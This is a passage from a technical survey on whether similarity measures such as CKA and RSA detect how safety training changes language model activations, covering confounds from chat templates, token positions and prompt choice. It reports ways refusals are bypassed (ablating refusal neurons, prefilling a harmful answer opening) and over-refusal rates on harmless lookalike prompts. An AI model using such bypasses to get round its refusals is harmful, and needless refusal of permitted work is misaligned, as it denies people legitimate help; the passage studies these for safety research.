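Safety training can change a model's activations greatly without increasing the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and the separation can be large even if training changes little. If training moves every activation at a layer by the same vector, the change may be large, but the separation stays the same. A base model may separate harmful prompts clearly before any safety training, because it has learned from ordinary text that requests for poison differ from requests for recipes.

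In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) plotted SAE features of Gemma-2-2B for safe and unsafe responses to measure how separate the two groups were in each layer. The groups overlapped in layers 0 to 6, began to diverge in layers 7 to 14, and were almost completely separate in layers 15 to 23. They became less distinct in the last two layers.

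They then used the features that differed most between the groups to choose starting values for LoRA safety training. With features from layer 20, 96.2% of the trained model's responses were safe, compared with 87.6% for ordinary LoRA. Features from layer 5, where the plot showed little separation, still gave 95.4%, the same as features from layer 15. Visible separation was therefore a poor guide to which layers had useful features for training.

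Zhu and colleagues' probes, described in the first section, show the opposite combination, with separation intact and behaviour altered.

An informal experiment in 2023 tested whether training changed the separation itself, comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version on concepts such as sycophancy and power-seeking. In each model, the direction for a concept was the average difference between activations for answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions started near 1 in the first layers, dropped, and for some concepts recovered to about 0.9 around layer 11 before falling again. This does not fit the view that training leaves the lower layers unchanged. The chat model had gone through general instruction tuning as well as safety training, so the experiment couldn't distinguish their effects.

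Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, used RSA to compare each model with human moral judgements rather than with its base model. Their human data placed everyday actions in ten moral categories, such as care, harm and betrayal, and recorded how typical each action was of its category. In related tests on 23 models, the base, instruction-tuned and safety-specialised versions of a model generally had similarly shaped curves across the layers.

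Li and colleagues then trained four chat models with DPO on about 251,000 of these judgements. The models soon gave the right moral verdict 69–78% of the time, but their RSA score against the human data, averaged over layers, barely changed from its starting value of about 0.05. The researchers conclude that the models learned to give the right verdicts without reorganising their moral concepts.

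The result suggests that training on outputs needn't bring a model's geometry closer to human judgement, but it doesn't show how much that geometry changed. If two lists of distances each correlate with a third at 0.05, their correlation with each other can be anything from −0.995 to 1. Training could have thoroughly rearranged the model's representations and still produced a score of 0.05.

The same study found that representational geometry can matter for safety. When Li and colleagues trained the models to match their internal similarities to the human ones, RSA scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.28. For Qwen3-8B, the success rate of attacks on one benchmark fell from 26% to 15%, whereas DPO raised it to 38%.

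### Refusal before safety training

Yu and colleagues started from true base models, which is unusual. They found that the models' existing refusals depended on small groups of MLP neurons, which they call refusal circuits.

One study switched individual MLP neurons on and off, without changing the weights, to find a small set responsible for refusals. The search looked for a set such that the model refuses when only those MLP neurons are on and complies with harmful requests when only those are off. Switching off the chosen neurons raised the share of harmful requests that three base models fulfilled from 33–48% to 88–91%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

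The comparison with random neurons is biased in favor of the circuits, because the search explicitly rewards sets whose removal makes the model comply. The search may partly have constructed a set that controls refusal instead of finding one that the model already used. Still, no weights changed, so pretraining alone had produced networks in which under 1% of the MLP neurons could determine whether the model refused.

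Yu and colleagues then followed the circuit in Llama-3-8B through 20 checkpoints of supervised safety training. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints declined from 0.98 to 0.78, and the base model's circuit had an overlap of about 0.60 with those found several steps into training.

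Each search began from the previous checkpoint's circuit, which keeps the overlap high, so this result is weak evidence of gradual change. Independent searches on a single checkpoint found circuits with an overlap of only 0.26. A model evidently has many sets of neurons that satisfy the search, so a new circuit at the next checkpoint might reflect a change in the model or just another of these sets. The overlap also pools neurons from the whole network, so it doesn't show at what depth the circuits differ.

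### Do the studies agree on depth?

| Study | Model | Training | Measure | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra | Gemma 3 1B, 26 layers | Refusals | Cosine change, raw and SAE | Layer 22 (of 7, 13 and 22) |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Refusals of jailbreaks | Effective rank | About layer 20 (supervised), last layer (DPO) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, 36 layers | Reasoning | CKA distance | Last layer |
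| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, 36 layers | Reasoning | Harmful-to-ordinary ratio | Layer 23 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, 28 layers | Reasoning | CKA distance | Last layer |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, 28 layers | Reasoning | Harmful-to-ordinary ratio | Layer 17 |

The results on where the change peaks agree better than the layer numbers suggest. Measures of the size of the change are largest at or near the top layer, as expected if differences accumulate with depth. The ratio peaks about two-thirds of the way up both Qwen models, and the effective rank peaks at a similar depth after supervised fine-tuning. That match could be a coincidence, because the effective rank counts directions while the ratio compares two sets of prompts, and the two kinds of training had opposite effects on refusal.

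Some of the remaining disagreement comes from where in the text the researchers measured activations. Pan et al. and Zhu et al. measured them just before the model replied, where a decision to refuse should be easiest to see. Chopra averaged over every token, which can hide a change concentrated in a few of them. For example, if similarity is 0.9 at one token and 1 at the other 49, the average is 0.998. Chopra also measured only three layers, too few to locate a peak.

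The starting models may matter most. Every model in the table had already learned to follow instructions and refuse at least some harmful requests, so further training could strengthen or weaken existing mechanisms. A base model might have to develop more of these mechanisms, possibly in different layers. Liu and colleagues found a weak correlation in the base version of Llama-2-7B, which gives some reason to expect a difference.

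## Whether the two models are given the same inputs

RSA and CKA compare two systems' responses to the same stimuli, so row 12 in both tables of responses must come from the same input. A researcher can give a base model and its tuned version the same sequence, because both split text into the same tokens. But that sequence can be typical of one model's training data and very unlike the other's, and the score then partly measures this difference.

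### Chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. Base models may have had little or no training on these tokens. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes an extreme case, an 8-billion-parameter base model in which the embeddings of the tokens that open and close a turn are exactly zero, because only the later instruction stage trains them. The two tokens therefore enter the network as the same vector. The embeddings are not zero in the 3-billion-parameter version, so the problem can differ between models in the same family.

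The prompt format can drastically change a model's behaviour. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gave chat-formatted prompts to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which produced gibberish. The paper therefore used plain questions for the base model and kept the chat template for the tuned one. In replies to introspective questions, the word "philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34% for the tuned model and under 9% for the base model. The paper acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and the template.

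Dropping the chat template for both models replaces one confound with another, because the tuned model is then tested outside the format in which it learned to refuse and much else besides.

| Format | What it keeps equal | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Template for both | The token sequence | A low score may come from the base model's confusion at unfamiliar markers |
| Plain text for both | The token sequence | A high score may mean only that the tuned model's chat behaviour stayed inactive |
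| Template for the tuned model only | Each model's usual conditions | The score counts the effect of the template as an effect of training |

Running both models in both formats helps to separate the two effects. Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the base model's activations at some token without and with the template, and $t_0$ and $t_1$ the tuned model's. Then

$$t_1 - b_0 = (t_0 - b_0) + (t_1 - t_0).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights on plain text, and the second is the effect of the template on the tuned model. The remaining cell, $b_1$, shows how much the template disturbs the base model. (The equation holds for activation vectors but not for CKA scores, which don't add up this way.)

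Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, ran three of the four cells on eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, using questions that invite a model to describe itself. Base models added a disclaimer such as "I'm just a language model" in 12% of replies. Tuned models did so in 36% of replies without the template and 53% with it. Maczan also averaged the middle-layer activations in each condition and drew a line from the base model's average to that of the tuned model with its template. The average for the tuned model without its template was 38% of the way along, so most of the shift along that line came from the template.

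Maczan treats the 38% only as supporting evidence. Its use here is also limited because it describes movement of the average activation, which CKA ignores, and because each model was processing its own replies, so the text differed as well as the format.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also separates the effect of tuning from that of prompt format, but in behaviour. It measures how far a model's answers stray from a target distribution. Qwen2.5 averaged about 0.20 before tuning. The tuned version averaged 0.32 in the base model's prompt format and, in a separate run, 0.54 with its chat template. A researcher who compared only the 0.20 and 0.54 results would have attributed the whole increase to the change in weights.

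The two models' inputs can differ in wording as well as in template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gave its base model plain text to complete, with the wrong answer stated as fact instead of as a user's opinion. It also ran the tuned model with its template but with the same impersonal wording as the base model. Any difference that remains in that comparison can't be due to wording, but it could still be due to the template.

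### Which token to measure

In a standard language model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Markers that come after the user's instruction therefore can't affect the activations at its last word, but markers before it can.

"The last prompt token" is ambiguous because a chat template usually ends the prompt with a marker that is the same for every prompt, rather than with the prompt's final word or punctuation mark. If only the tuned model gets the template, the analysis compares its representation of that marker with the base model's representation of a word or punctuation mark.

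The two positions also carry different information. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that chat models encode whether a request is harmful at the last token of the instruction, and whether they will refuse it at the last token of the template that follows. It also found that fine-tuning that reversed the models' refusals had little effect on their internal judgement of harmfulness. A comparison at the end of the instruction could therefore give a similarity near 1, while one a few tokens later shows a large change.

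*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives similar evidence. It took the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through a reply, and found that activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content far better than activations at the reply's own words. This held in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and other chat models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version on a mix of web and chat text, and also found that template tokens play a key part in what is specific to the chat model.

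The tokens with the clearest safety signal are also the least familiar to the base model, so it is hard to tell whether a low similarity score there comes from safety training or from the unfamiliar input. Leaving these tokens out makes the inputs more comparable but drops the positions where safety training probably had the most effect. It seems best to measure similarity both at these tokens and at the remaining ones, and to report the results separately.

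Even when the final token is identical, the two models may be at different stages of computing a reply. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct from its last-layer activations before it had generated anything. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.61 to 0.87 for instruction-tuned models but only 0.50 to 0.63 for Llama base models. After the models generated one token, the scores rose more for the base models. Part of the difference at the last prompt token may therefore arise because the tuned model prepares its answer earlier.

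Averaging over all tokens avoids choosing a position, but it dilutes a change confined to a few tokens, as in Chopra's measurements. It can also make prompt length matter more than content, because the first token often has extreme activations and counts for more in the average of a short prompt.

### The first few tokens of the answer

All these positions lie in the prompt, but safety training acts on what the model writes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that it changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then fed the same requests and answers to a base model and its safety-trained version and measured, at each position $k$ in the answer,

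$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

the divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, given the request $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<k}$. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

The first few words of a reply can determine whether the rest is harmful. The tuned Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. When they instead supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the tuned models' share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

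Their explanation is that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than the opening of a refusal. People who write example replies rarely start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so the reward rarely depends on what it would do after one.

"Shallow" here refers to positions in the text, not layers. A change in the first few answer tokens could come from weights anywhere in the network, so the finding doesn't support the top-layers claim. A low divergence later in the answer also doesn't show that the activations there are unchanged, because different activations can lead to the same prediction.

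The result shows that a comparison on prompts alone can miss changes in how the model predicts answer tokens after the first. The model predicts the first answer token at the last position of the prompt, so measuring there can capture a change in that prediction. It predicts later tokens at positions inside the answer, which the comparison doesn't include.

Alignment need not be this shallow. *SAVeR²* trains reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and rewards them for assessing a request's safety in that working. It averages the same divergence over a set of responses:

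$$\overline{D}_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_k}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

where $S_k$ contains the responses with at least $k$ tokens. On safety data, the divergence stayed high throughout the response. On general data it stayed low.

The contrast with the 2024 result fits the difference in training, since a model that must discuss safety at length has to change its predictions across many tokens. But the "base" in this study also differs, because it is a DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model that had already been trained extensively after pretraining. The averages at later positions also come from fewer, longer responses, which may not be typical.

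#### One fixed answer or two different ones

If researchers measure activations while each model writes its own answer, the two models' inputs will usually differ from the first token where the answers diverge. Suppose the base model starts listing instructions and the tuned model refuses. Their activations will differ greatly, but so would a single model's activations on those two texts. Running the base model alone on both texts would show how much of the difference comes from the text.

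Giving both models the same fixed answer solves this, but researchers must then choose whose answer to use. Qi and colleagues used text from a third model, so their results for later tokens describe models already partway through a harmful answer, which a tuned model seldom starts by itself. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) instead had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write each answer and compared its token probabilities with the base model's on that text.

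The per-token KL divergences add up to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers only if they are averaged over answers sampled from the tuned model. To compare activations, it makes sense to give both models the same two fixed answers to each request, a refusal and an attempt to comply, and to score the first ten or so positions of each. A change that appears only in the refusals would suggest that the tuned model processes refusals differently, while a change that appears in both is more general.

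### How the choice of stimuli can decide the score

Even when the format, position and answer text all match, the score depends on which stimuli the researcher picked. Merchant and colleagues found that BERT changed more on text from its training tasks than on Wikipedia, and Zhu and colleagues found different CKA profiles for harmful and ordinary prompts.

Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, studied this dependence in 64 vision models and 23 sets of images. They computed the CKA of every pair of models on each set and found that pairs that were relatively similar on one set were often not relatively similar on another. The consistency of these similarities across sets depended strongly on the training objective. It was higher for self-supervised models, which train on images without labels, than for models trained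 to classify images or to match them with text. Architecture and size made little difference.

Similarity scores varied least between datasets for model pairs whose average was very high or very low, and most for pairs in the middle. A base model and its tuned version usually score very high, which is mildly reassuring. But a score close to 1 has little room to vary, and the differences that matter in a layer-wise profile are small.

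#### When different features give matching distances

The stimuli can also produce a high score between systems that rely on different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), using networks that classify photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They trained one network on ordinary photographs and the others on photographs with a single coloured pixel added in a position that gave away the category. Those networks learned to classify by the pixel alone. Their accuracy was perfect with the pixel and close to chance without it.

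In one version, the researchers placed the pixels so that categories the ordinary network represented as far apart had pixels that were far apart in the image. On photographs containing the pixel, the RSA score between the network in this version and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances. On photographs without the pixel, it was low in every version.

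Dujmović and colleagues call it a mimic effect when systems that use different features match, and a modulation effect when the score depends on the test images. They got the same result with brain data, where a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did.

Their last experiment suggests that this kind of confound can arise without pixels arranged to match a distance table, which nobody's data contain. They used the images from the comparison of monkeys and humans described earlier, and placed the pixels by hand according to the obvious hierarchy, with animate things near one another and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. They consulted no brain data, yet the pixel network matched the human recordings as well as an ordinary network did. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy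 could have this effect. They acknowledge that the experiments show such confounds are plausible but don't establish that confounds explain any published result.

A tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so it is unlikely to have replaced its features wholesale. A likelier problem is that it has gained a new feature that closely tracks an old one on the test prompts. In a typical test set, harmful requests concern weapons, drugs and hacking, while harmless ones concern recipes and travel. The harmful requests may also be consistently longer, especially if they include jailbreaks. A base model that separates prompts only by topic or length then has much the same distances between them as a tuned model that also separates them by harmfulness.

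In the six-layer example from earlier, the choice of prompts determines whether CKA detects the new signal. The base model encoded only the topic, as 1 or −1, and the tuned model added a signal of size $s$ for harmfulness. Each topic had one harmful and one ordinary prompt, and with $s = 1.6$ CKA fell to 0.364. If both harmful prompts had been on one topic and both ordinary prompts on the other, the signal would only have increased the distance between the two topics, and CKA would have stayed at exactly 1, however strong the signal.

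Partial confounding gives values in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between topic and harmfulness across the prompts, and each splits the prompts in half,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{1+s^2\rho^2}{\sqrt{1+2s^2\rho^2+s^4}}.$$

When nine in ten prompts follow the pattern, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the score is 0.80 instead of 0.36. The tuned model is the same in each case, so the difference in score comes only from the prompts.

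### A matched set of prompts

A better stimulus set varies harmfulness while holding topic and length as constant as possible. It needs four kinds of text on each topic. These examples about door locks are all 17 words long.

| Kind | Example | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | The lock on a front door holds its pins in place until someone inserts the right key. | General change, even outside conversation |
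| Harmless instruction | Explain how the lock on a front door holds its pins until someone inserts the right key. | Change in how the model handles instructions |
| Harmful request | Explain how to open the lock on a stranger's front door at night without leaving any trace. | The above, plus any change specific to safety |
| Harmless lookalike | Explain how to open the lock on my own front door at night after losing my key. | Change triggered by suspicious wording |

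Lookalikes, which are harmless requests worded like harmful ones, help separate the effect of harm from the effect of wording. If harmful requests score lower than lookalikes, the change probably has to do with harm. If the two score equally low and other harmless instructions score higher, the tuned model may be reacting to phrases like "open the lock". Existing collections such as XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject can supply lookalikes, but someone would still have to match them with the other prompts.

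*SAVeR²* reports that its starting model refused 3%, 3% and 8% of the harmless prompts in those three collections. Safety training without lookalikes in the data raised the refusal rates to 42%, 36% and 65%. When the training data included lookalikes, the rates were 10%, 18% and 39%. A lookalike that the tuned model refuses may affect its activations much as a harmful request does, so researchers should record each model's response to every prompt.

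Each of the four kinds of text should get its own layer-wise profile, computed from several hundred prompts, and all four should cover the same topics. Matching the topics makes it less likely that one kind scores lower merely because its prompts are more alike, a possible problem with Zhu and colleagues' ratio. The bootstrap for the error bars should resample whole topics, since the four texts on a topic are not independent.

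Separate scores for the four kinds of input can't detect when one whole kind shifts relative to the others. If training moves all the harmful requests in the same direction by the same amount, as it might when a model learns to treat them as one class, the distances among them don't change and their score stays at 1. Researchers should therefore also report the distances between the averages of the four kinds in each model, relative to the spread within each kind.

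Both models should receive the instructions, requests and lookalikes with and without the template, and the ordinary text only without it. Measuring at the last word of the text, the last template token and the opening of the two fixed answers would cover the positions discussed above.

Matching removes only the confounds that researchers thought of. The harmful requests above still mention a stranger, while their lookalikes mention "my own" door, so a model could separate them by pronouns. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely removes such confounds from complex stimuli, and they recommend testing on more varied datasets. For language models, that could mean having other people write a second set of prompts on different topics and checking whether the profile keeps its shape.

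## Changes that a high similarity score can hide

Even with well-matched prompts, representations can change in an important way while the score stays near 1. The change may be in directions with little variance, or it may be a rotation, which RSA and CKA usually ignore. The score may also be high mainly because both models received the same text.

### Changes in low-variance directions

Suppose a base model's activations at some layer vary along eleven directions, one with a variance of 100 and ten with a variance of 1 each. Fine-tuning keeps the first direction and replaces the other ten with new directions of the same variance. The prompts' positions along these new directions are unrelated to anything in the base model, so most of what the layer encoded about a prompt is gone.

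As its eigenvalue form shows, linear CKA weights each match by the product of the two variances. The surviving direction therefore contributes 100 × 100 to the numerator, and the others contribute nothing:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 10\times 1^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}010} \approx 0.999.$$

RSA is no more sensitive to this change than CKA. If the prompts are normally distributed along every direction, the Pearson correlation between the two models' squared distances is also 0.999. Normalised Procrustes similarity is 100/110, or 0.91, and the mean squared CCA correlation is 1/11, or 0.09. With a hundred small directions instead of ten, fine-tuning would have replaced half of the total variance, and CKA would still be 0.99.

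This matters for safety because researchers have linked refusal to one or a few directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on benign prompts from its average on prompts it should refuse. *EmoRSS* (2026) extends a single refusal direction to a small subspace of related SAE features. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that refusals of harmless requests spread over more components than refusals of harmful ones. A change in how a model refuses could therefore affect only a few directions out of thousands.

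How much those directions affect CKA depends on the prompts. If half the prompts are harmful, the direction that separates them from the rest may be the largest component, as in the four-prompt example. On ordinary text, that direction might have only a hundredth of the largest component's variance, like the small directions above, and losing it would then lower CKA by about 0.0001.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a real network's representation they could remove before a similarity score detected the change. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and compared what remained with the original. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models pretrained from different random seeds. To measure how much information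 each deletion removed, they used a linear probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) | About 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. CKA did not detect the loss until only about 23 of the 768 components in a BERT layer remained. PWCCA, which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activity, was the most sensitive to the deletions, but it was also very sensitive to the random seed. By this measure, layer 7 of one network was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network.

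The seed baseline is lenient for a tuned model because the model starts as a copy of its base. Fine-tuning may also change a layer in other ways than deleting its smallest components, which is the kind of change CKA is least able to detect. The experiment still shows that a layer can lose most of the information a probe could decode from it while CKA drops no lower than it would between two ordinary training runs.

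A second test by Ding and colleagues is closer to safety fine-tuning because it compared 100 models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT, differing only in their fine-tuning seed. The models performed similarly on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues checked whether models whose representations differed more from those of the most accurate model also fell further behind it in accuracy. Averaged over layers, the rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA. Similarity measured on ordinary test sentences therefore gave some information about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, though CKA gave the least. On two other stress tests, where the pretraining seed also varied, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25.

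Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much a score falls when noise replaces a single component of variance $\lambda_k$:

$$1-\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad 1-\text{Procrustes similarity} \approx \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

For one of the ten small directions in the example, these are 0.0001 and 0.009.

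They also started with random numbers and adjusted them to be as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains. For one set of recordings, CKA came close to 1 even though the artificial data revealed less than the real data about whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. They found no general threshold for a good score. On a rescaled version of Procrustes similarity, 0.5 might be good enough for one dataset, while another needed more than 0.8. The experiment shows that a high score can hide missing information, but because they built the data to score well, it doesn't show whether training is likely to produce such a case.

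Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, retrained an image classifier to raise the CKA between all its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%. In the last hidden layer, the retraining had moved the representations of some images of a single class far from everything else, which creates the kind of large component that dominates CKA.

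#### Nearby prompts

A similarity score over all pairs of prompts can also hide changes among the closest pairs. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) gives an example with 20 points in five clusters. When the points within each cluster trade places and the clusters stay where they are, the RSA score is still 0.93, but the correlation over nearest-neighbour pairs alone is −0.16.

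They then compared 16 language models on sentences from the web. RSA averaged about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 among the nearest neighbours. Part of that drop comes from selection, because choosing pairs that are close in either model lowers the correlation by itself. When they grouped sentences by shared meaning, task, context or type of content instead, RSA was 0.44 to 0.52, about the same as for a varied set of sentences (0.48). It fell to 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form.

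Most of these models were unrelated, so a base model and its tuned version should agree more closely. But a harmful request and its harmless lookalike probably have similar representations, and a change in the distance between them would barely affect a score computed over all pairs of inputs.

### Rotated representations

If fine-tuning multiplied every activation vector at a layer by the same rotation matrix $Q$, the table of dot products would stay the same:

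$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

If fine-tuning applies the same rotation to every activation, CKA is exactly 1, as is RSA with Euclidean or cosine distance, but probes and later layers that rely on the old coordinates now use the wrong ones. Suppose the first coordinate encodes whether a prompt is harmful and the second encodes its topic, and a quarter turn swaps them. A probe trained on the base model to detect harm now detects topic, so it does no better than chance on a balanced set of prompts. A later layer that used the first coordinate to trigger refusals now triggers them based on topic. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a random rotation would leave the probe's direction almost at right angles to the one it needs, with a typical cosine of about 1/64.

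A model with a perfect score may therefore no longer work at all, or it may behave exactly as before if training also rotated the later layers' weights to match.

Ignoring rotations makes sense for separately trained networks. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compared different pretrained models of the same width and found high CKA but extremely low cosine similarity between their activations. Ignoring rotations makes less sense when the axes already have a fixed meaning. In their survey of similarity measures, Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings with an axis that runs from "bright" to "dark", where a rotated copy is not equivalent to the original.

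Because a tuned model inherits its base's coordinates, a researcher can centre both sets of activations and measure the relative change directly:

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert X-Y\rVert_F}{\lVert X\rVert_F}.$$

In the example with eleven directions, $\delta$ is $\sqrt{20/110}$, or 0.43, although CKA is 0.999, and for the quarter turn $\delta$ is 1.41 although CKA is 1. Procrustes distance is the numerator of $\delta$ after the rotation that best aligns the two sets of activations. It cannot exceed the direct distance, and a large gap between the two suggests that much of the change was a rotation. The researcher should fit the rotation on one set of prompts and measure the distance on another, because with few prompts and thousands of coordinates, a rotation can make unrelated activations match well.

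Not every form of direct comparison is stricter. As with uncentred CKA, a large shared offset can keep the cosine similarity between uncentred vectors near 1 even when training has scrambled the differences between prompts. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a similar effect in base and tuned models of three sizes. Average readings from the same 171 emotion probes before and after tuning correlated above 0.996 at each size, but much of that agreement came from each model's average activation. The changes in the readings were much less consistent across sizes, with those in the largest model correlating at only 0.23 and 0.17 with those in the smaller two.

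Large components can dominate direct comparisons too, even after centring. Chopra's SAE features, for instance, changed far more than the raw cosine similarities suggested.

### When to trust the shared coordinates

Direct comparison requires that the tuned weights started from that base model's weights. Sharing an architecture or model family is not enough.

The residual stream helps keep the coordinates fixed. Each block adds to the stream, so a block that rotated its input would have to cancel the old vector and write a new one. This is possible but would take a large, coordinated change.

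*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) matched the coordinates of a base model with those of a version tuned for maths, allowing any reordering and changes of sign. About 96% of coordinates matched the same coordinate in the other model, but the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. Most coordinates had kept their positions even though their activations had changed considerably. The paper describes this as a pattern in ordinary fine-tuning that isn't guaranteed to hold.

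Partial rotations seem to occur. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) derived a map of behaviours from a model's activations. It found that base models and their instruction-tuned versions were especially well aligned, but that supervised fine-tuning could still substantially rotate the map.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that rotation can depend on who wrote the text. It grouped tokens by quantities such as entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and compared each group's average activations in a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On text that the tuned model had not written, the cosine similarity was between 0.33 and 0.74 for every quantity but one. On the tuned model's own replies, it was negative for every quantity, from −0.06 to −0.38, though the groups kept much the same relative arrangement. A score that ignores rotation would miss most of that difference. The tuned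 weights were the same in both cases, so the further rotation came from the model processing its own text.

A probe can still work after a partial rotation. A direction that turns by 30 degrees has a cosine of 0.87 with its original direction, which may be enough to separate two well-spaced groups. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on base models continued to work on distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs.

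Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training a probe. That paper points out that doing this separately for each model puts the two directions being compared in slightly different coordinate systems, so it used the base model's standard deviations for both. In its experiments, this choice changed the cosines by at most 0.025.

Before relying on direct comparison, a researcher can check at each layer that most coordinates still match those in the base model, and that a rotation fitted on one set of prompts only slightly improves the match on another. If the rotation improves the match a lot, the direct distance is still correct, but it partly measures a change of coordinates that later layers may have adapted to.

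### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can have similar representations because they received the same inputs, even if they learned nothing in common. Davari and colleagues compared an image network trained normally with one trained on random labels, which it could only memorise, and one left untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the normal network and each of the others was fairly high. But the filters in those layers, which determine what patterns a network detects, looked completely different, and linear probes showed that the features were not equally useful.

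The mathematics of a random first layer shows why this can happen. If $X$ now stands for the inputs themselves and $W$ for the layer's weights, the table of dot products after a linear layer is

$$(XW)(XW)^\top = X(WW^\top)X^\top.$$

When the layer has many units with independent random weights, $WW^\top$ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The table is then nearly a multiple of $XX^\top$, the similarities between the inputs. Two such layers with different random weights will have very similar tables because both largely preserve the arrangement of their inputs.

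Something similar happens in the early layers of a language model, where a token's representation is its embedding plus what the first blocks have added. Two prompts that share many words will tend to have similar average representations in both the base and fine-tuned models, regardless of which features those blocks compute.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found that the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at every depth on web text, but differed in the later layers on instructions. The paper suggests that the early layers may handle input parsing and basic grammar, which a model needs with or without instruction tuning. This is plausible, especially since the tuned model started from the base model's weights. But the early layers would probably look fairly similar even if they had learned different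 features, so a high score there is weak evidence that the features are the same. The higher an unrelated network would score on the same prompts, the weaker that evidence is.

### Which measures detect known differences

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on networks with known differences. In several tests, they trained each group of models differently and checked whether each measure scored pairs from the same group as more similar than pairs from different groups. In others, they used models that differed only in their random seeds and checked whether pairs with less similar representations also differed more in accuracy or output. The language models, all fine-tuned to classify text, were BERT, its relative ALBERT, and SmolLM2, a generative model with 1.7 billion parameters.

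Linear CKA ranked first overall on language models but only eighth on vision models and 11th on networks that process graphs. Its results on individual tests were uneven.

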